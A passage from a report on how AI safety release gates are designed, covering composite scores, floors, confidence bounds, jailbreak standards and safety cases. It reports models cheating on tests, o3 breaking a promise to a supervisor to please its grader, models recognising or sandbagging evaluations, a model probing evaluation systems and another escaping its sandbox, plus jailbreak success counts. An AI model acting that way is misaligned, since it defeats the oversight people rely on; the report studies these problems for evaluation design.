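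- METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on one set of software tasks, and did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model can do.
- In records of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce classed nearly 2% as severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight.

These studies define cheating differently, and an overview of reward hacking naturally collects striking cases. They also don't compare the same task with the rule visible and hidden, so they can't show how much of the cheating comes from seeing the rule. Findings conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, while results on another benchmark, SpecBench, showed the opposite.

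Hiding the scoring rule doesn't guarantee that a model won't try to reach it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a set-up mistake had made impossible. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert but doing no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its detection program may miss cases.

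### Siding with the grader

A model that acts to please its grader and one that acts as its developer intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

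Putting the information in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe it or might recognise it as a test. After training, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
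| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents, so its behaviour changed mainly because it believed that the grader rewards honesty. If this test were the honesty indicator in a composite, with a weight of 25%, the same late version would score 91 or 13 out of 100 on it, depending on what it believed about the grader, and its composite score would move by 19.5 points. A high result would show a buyer only that the model expects honesty to be rewarded.

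The pattern also appeared in a task about falsifying reports and in harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model's choices grew during the training run, while choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. Other researchers had already trained two open models in a way that taught them to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points in the modified gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the unmodified version, and 15 points in the modified Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the unmodified version.

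The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The extra training may also have had unintended side effects on the models. Still, it is hard to see how a side effect would produce such a large gap between two copies of the late version and only a small one between copies of the early version.

### Recognising a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from AISI, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding work, 413 of them from tests. It measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did best in its family.

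These figures also depend on the method. Which model had produced a real record explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, so a model may partly be recognising another model's style. The study measures what models can do when asked, so it doesn't show whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, likewise argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

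*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, looked for suspicion in the models' visible reasoning. It found suspicion in 19% of hazardous single-step tasks and in 6% of hazardous tasks where the model kept receiving feedback. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it voiced suspicion and in 39% of the others.

If suspicion of being tested caused the whole difference and arose in half of the tests, the model would look 7.5 points safer on this indicator than it is in use. At a weight of 25%, that would add 1.9 points to the composite, nearly twice what R needs to pass. But the model may voice suspicion more often when a hazard is obvious, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a test, then concluded that it was probably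 expected to do the task, and did it.

Other results are just as divided. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which open models' stated awareness of being evaluated had little causal effect on their benchmark results, and another in which reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed, and the models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar evidence. A gate's published rules could end up in the next model's training data, and searching that model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test might not reveal their effect.

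Recognizing a test can also lower a model's score. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation is real, or may deliberately do poorly on a test of its capabilities. Doing poorly on a test of dangerous capabilities helps the model pass.

### How close the experiments come to a real gate

The rubric studies use the same arithmetic as a composite gate, so they are good evidence about weights and compensation. They are less informative about safety, because most of their criteria concern the content and style of medical and scientific answers. They also provide little evidence about thresholds. Every extra point raised the reward, so the results don't show whether a model that knew the pass mark would stop there, as the developers in the previous section do. Højmark and colleagues tested honesty, which is closer to safety, but their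 documents described a single preference and no formula.

Their method could be adapted to test a gate directly. Researchers could train copies of a model on documents that describe the same safety gate with different weights, then check whether each copy does better on the indicators its documents weight most heavily. They could also vary the threshold, giving it as 80 in some copies' documents and 90 in others', and check whether the scores change with it. A clear difference between copies would be strong evidence that the formula shapes behaviour. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because Højmark and colleagues found that models don't always apply such implanted knowledge in complex tasks.

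## Which gate designs hold up better, and what do they cost?

A floor on each indicator is the easiest way to stop a system like Q, and requiring a system to pass under a range of weights settles many disputes about weights. Neither deals with measurement error, which takes more testing to reduce. Every extra condition stops some systems that are safe enough, and in most designs somebody still has to decide the close cases.

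### Floors under a composite score

Requiring a floor of 60 on each indicator, as well as a composite score of at least 80, stops Q and still passes P. Euro NCAP combines minimums with a total in much the same way. Floors need no extra tests, and they work the same whatever the weights are.

The main drawback of setting a floor for each indicator is that more sound systems fail. If ten independent floors each wrongly fail a sound system 5% of the time, only about 60% of sound systems clear all ten (0.95¹⁰). To keep the overall rate of false failures at 5%, each floor's rate can be only about 0.5%. With 100 tests per indicator, a system needs a true score of about 67 to have a 95% chance of clearing one floor of 60. To have the same chance of clearing ten such floors, it needs about 72 on every indicator.

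Using only three floors, for hazards that cause irreversible harm, cuts the share of sound systems that fail to 14%. Evaluators can also let a system retake a failed test with new questions, which lowers a sound system's chance of failing to 0.25% on a given floor and 2.5% across ten floors. But a retake also helps dangerous systems. One that had a 10% chance of getting past a floor now has a 19% chance. That increase may be acceptable for an honesty floor, but hardly for one that screens for biological misuse.

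Each floor also adds a threshold to justify. A floor of 40 would let Q through, and choosing 60 over 40 means judging how badly an agent is allowed to behave.

### Passing under every agreed weighting

Suppose the developer, the buyers and the evaluator agree, before anyone has seen a result, that each of the four weights may be anywhere from 15% to 35%. A system passes if its lowest score under any allowed weights is at least 80, fails if its highest is below 80, and otherwise goes to review. P's lowest score is 80.6, so it passes. Q and R can each score above or below 80 depending on the weights, so both go to review.

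For this range, the lowest score is

S − 0.10 × (sum of the two best results − sum of the two worst)

where S is the score with equal weights. The deduction is 0.4 points for P and 5.6 for Q, so an uneven system needs a larger margin above the threshold. It still doesn't replace a floor. A system with three 100s and a 43 on conduct scores at least 80 under every weighting in the range, because 0.35 × 43 + 0.65 × 100 = 80.05.

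The width of the range determines how many systems go to review. With weights from 20% to 30%, Q and R still go to review, but with weights from 23% to 27%, Q passes and R fails. A developer with a system like Q therefore has an incentive to argue for a narrow range.

*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a similar approach for systems such as facial recognition. It uses "threshold stability zones" to describe how much a system's status depends on the threshold, and it sets out escalation steps for unstable cases. But if reviewers approve nearly everything they receive, the review delays systems and stops very few of them. Publishing the reviewers' approval rate would at least show when this happens.

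### Passing on the lower confidence bound

P passes under every weighting in the range, but it may owe its 81 to luck. A gate can guard against this by requiring

S − 1.645 × SE ≥ 80

The left side is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. With 100 tests per indicator, it is 77.8 for P and 79.4 for Q, so both fail. If further testing left the scores unchanged, Q would pass with about 170 tests per indicator, while P would need 1,040. Used alone, this rule would therefore approve Q, which scored 44 on conduct, with far fewer tests than the more balanced P.

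P's developer would also be unwise to stop at 1,040 tests per indicator, because that many give P only an even chance of passing if its true score is exactly 81. An 80% chance takes about 2,400 per indicator, or some 9,500 in all. Better systems need fewer tests. One with a true score of 85 on all four indicators passes about 88% of the time with 100 tests on each, compared with more than 99% without the confidence requirement.

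Evaluators who test close cases further have to be careful about when they stop. A system with a true score of exactly 80 has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten separate attempts. Adding new tests to the old ones and checking after each batch raises the chance by a smaller amount. Evaluators can fix the number of tests in advance, or use a bound that stays valid however often they check the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) constructs such a bound for the chance that the next input causes a failure nobody has seen yet. Testing stops once the bound falls below a set limit. The method assumes that evaluators draw inputs independently from one fixed distribution, so it suits everyday errors better than attacks by people searching for a weakness.

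Floors can use confidence bounds too. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a gate for agents that modify themselves. An update passes only if

- the lower bound of the improvement reaches a set margin on at least one target measure, and
- the lower bound of the change on every protected measure stays above a small tolerated loss.

Suppose the tolerated loss is one point and a protected measure shows no change, with a margin of error of two points. The lower bound is −2, so the update doesn't pass. The evaluator also subtracts an allowance for grading error, which shows whether more tests or better graders would resolve an inconclusive result. But if the evaluator compares each update only with the previous version, ten tolerated losses could add up to ten points.

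Requiring the lower confidence bound to clear the floor on every indicator takes many tests. Suppose a system's true score is 72 on each of ten indicators, and each floor is 60. With 100 tests per indicator, the system would pass less than one time in five. With 1,000 per indicator, or 10,000 in all, it would almost always pass.

Even that isn't enough for rare failures, because a clean record from a small sample is weak evidence. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a control group of 20 components produced no false signals, yet the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-signal rate was still 13.9%. This counted as a pass because the threshold set beforehand was 20%, but it would have failed with a threshold of 10%.

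*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many clean tests it takes to tell a given harm rate from one half as high. Reducing the odds of the higher rate a hundredfold takes 915 tests if that rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. How large a reduction to require depends on how much worse an unsafe release would be than a needless delay. If it would be 99 times as bad, the developer should release only when the chance that the system is unsafe is below 1%.

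A gate needs fewer tests if it uses better attacks instead of more prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing team breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. A single failed attempt by that team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. A high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test, because if the team broke both kinds of model equally often, a failed attempt would give no evidence about which kind it was testing.

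A gate can also pass a system together with the supervision it needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. For each agent, they looked for the cheapest rule for sending answers to a clinician that would reach a target of 76% correct. They then checked the rule, unchanged, on new cases so that it wouldn't qualify if it had fitted the first cases by chance.

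GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right on its own and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A pass mark between their scores would have approved only GPT-5.4, which needs 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases. The result holds only as long as the hospital keeps paying for those reviews and the clinicians stay as accurate as the evaluation assumed.

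### Limits on expected harm

A limit on expected harm does away with weights, and with the capped scale that helps Q pass. In their place it needs estimates of how much damage a system would add. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists what the estimate requires for each kind of attack:

1. The number of attackers, how often each tries in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
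2. The same figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI, as a baseline.
3. Test results that indicate how much an AI system would help.
4. Experts' estimates of how those test results change each figure.
5. A simulation that combines the experts' uncertainty into a range for the total.

Suppose 50 groups each attack 20 times a year. An attack has three steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 50% of the time, and an attack that gets through all three causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage without AI is 1,000 × 0.10 × $1 million, or $100 million a year. If experts think the AI system raises the chance of success at the second step from 40% to 48%, it adds $20 million a year to the expected damage. If they think the chance rises only to 44%, it adds $10 million. If the gate allows at most $15 million of added damage a year, a disagreement of four percentage points decides whether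 the system passes.

The errors also multiply. If the errors are independent and each of the six factors has a 90% interval from half to twice its best estimate, the 90% interval for the product runs from about one fifth to five and a half times its best estimate. To be 95% confident that total damage stays below a limit, a developer would need a best estimate below a fifth of that limit.

Getting estimates from experts also takes up their time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore uses language models to produce estimates as well, and compares them with those of human experts. A gate that uses language models this way should at least not let the system being assessed supply the estimates.

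This design is also fragile, but when people disagree about its inputs, they can investigate the facts. For example, they can use incident reports to check whether a step succeeds 44% or 48% of the time. They can't check a weight this way, because no observation can show that honesty deserves 25% of the total. This is a real advantage for fraud, but a small one for pandemics because there are almost no incidents to count.

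### A shared minimum without a composite

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026. The standard uses no total score or weights. Its test is whether common jailbreaks can reliably get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an expert, and screened these on small sets of requests. They then tried the jailbreaks that passed screening on 72 harmful requests per domain. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

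| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The researchers don't pool results across domains, so a strong result in one can't hide a weak result in another. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where its predecessor had ten, but it had at least as many as its predecessor in each of the other four domains. Averaging the five domains could have made this look like an overall improvement.

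Under the standard, a failing model is easier to break than it needs to be, since other developers already use defences that work. Passing doesn't certify a model as secure, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". That caution is justified, because zero successes in 1,000 random jailbreaks is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%, so about 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations could still work. Version 1.0 also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. A program that refuses everything would pass, so a buyer needs a separate limit on needless refusals.

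The 75% threshold is fairly robust. Timm and colleagues varied it between 60% and 90%, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreaks. The cost labels are less stable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's median cost across domains is $393, which is labeled "weak". If the attacker screens each jailbreak on 20 requests instead of 8, the median rises to $667 and the label becomes "moderate", although the ranking of the models stays the same. A procurement rule based on whether any universal jailbreak is found would avoid the instability of one based on the label.

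Grading errors are a bigger concern. The automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that people had identified, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. If these rates applied to every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to get a measured success rate of 75%. In biology, where the judges missed a third of successful attacks, a jailbreak that worked every time would be measured at 67% and could never count as universal. The true effect must be smaller, because the same judges did find ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect comparisons between models, which may well be right, but missed attacks still make a minimum standard easier to pass.

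A shared standard also requires agreement on what to test. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is not yet an agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work.

Separate results can still give a clear ranking. In November 2026, Gray Swan measured break rates of 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse on GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon's figures were 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%. GPT-6.2 Astra is better on all three, so comparing the two models on these measures doesn't require weights. Deciding whether either is safe enough still requires a threshold.

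### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument from evidence, so it can include an explanation of why a test is relevant and how several safeguards work together, which a weighted sum cannot. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI models as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

An argument can also be fragile. Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on two main claims. The first is that an AI system pursuing its own goals would need both great skill at stealth and an understanding of its situation to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these. Both claims must be true, so a reader who is 80% sure of each, with independent doubts, should be only 64% sure of the whole argument.

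*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, disputes the first part with historical examples of harm that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. The paper also found that the safety case doesn't define "severe harm", and that it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

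The review took six people one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. That much labor costs little compared with training a frontier model, but three months is a long time when developers release new models every few months.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made. They criticise AI developers for writing safety cases after development to justify release. Aviation engineers build the case while they design the aircraft, so the argument can still change the design. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the strength of a safety case is that its argument can be fitted to the system. But that flexibility also lets a developer who wants to release a model look for an argument that permits it.

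### The case for a simple formula

Even if every criticism of composite scores is correct, the usual alternative, a group of people who read the evidence and decide, may be at least as fragile. The group's implicit weights may change with the mood of the meeting or the timing of a competitor's launch, and nobody can recalculate its decision with different weights. Dawes's studies, in which equal weights beat the average expert, give some reason to expect this fragility.

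A published formula is also harder to relax under commercial pressure. A company that releases a model with a score of 78 when the threshold is 80 has to break its own rule or change it, and outsiders can see either one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that got around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and had restored access weeks later with new monitoring. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new monitoring caught considerably more of the model's bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. The post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that the standard for this decision was never really formalised. The decision may have been right, but without a required catch rate set beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring was good enough or the company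 was just ready to continue.

Discretion can also be stricter than a rule, because people can react to a danger that no indicator covers, while a formula gives it a weight of zero. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without any published formula that required it, and in August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

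These arguments are compatible if reviewers may stop a system that passes the formula but may not release one that fails it. Commercial pressure then has less influence on the decision, and reviewers can still block a release over an unexpected danger. The drawback is that a safe system that fails by bad luck has to wait for a retest, even if everyone is sure it is safe.

### What a published gate should disclose

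The test questions can stay private, but a developer or regulator that publishes a gate should disclose:

- every indicator, and the known hazards that no indicator covers
- the scale, weights, aggregation rule, threshold and floors, with a reason for each and the date they were fixed
- the range of weights agreed beforehand, and the lowest and highest score within it
- the result on each indicator, with the number of tests, the margin of error and the graders' error rates
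- the treatment of missing results, close cases and repeat attempts, including how many attempts the developer made
- who can overrule the result, and every case in which they did
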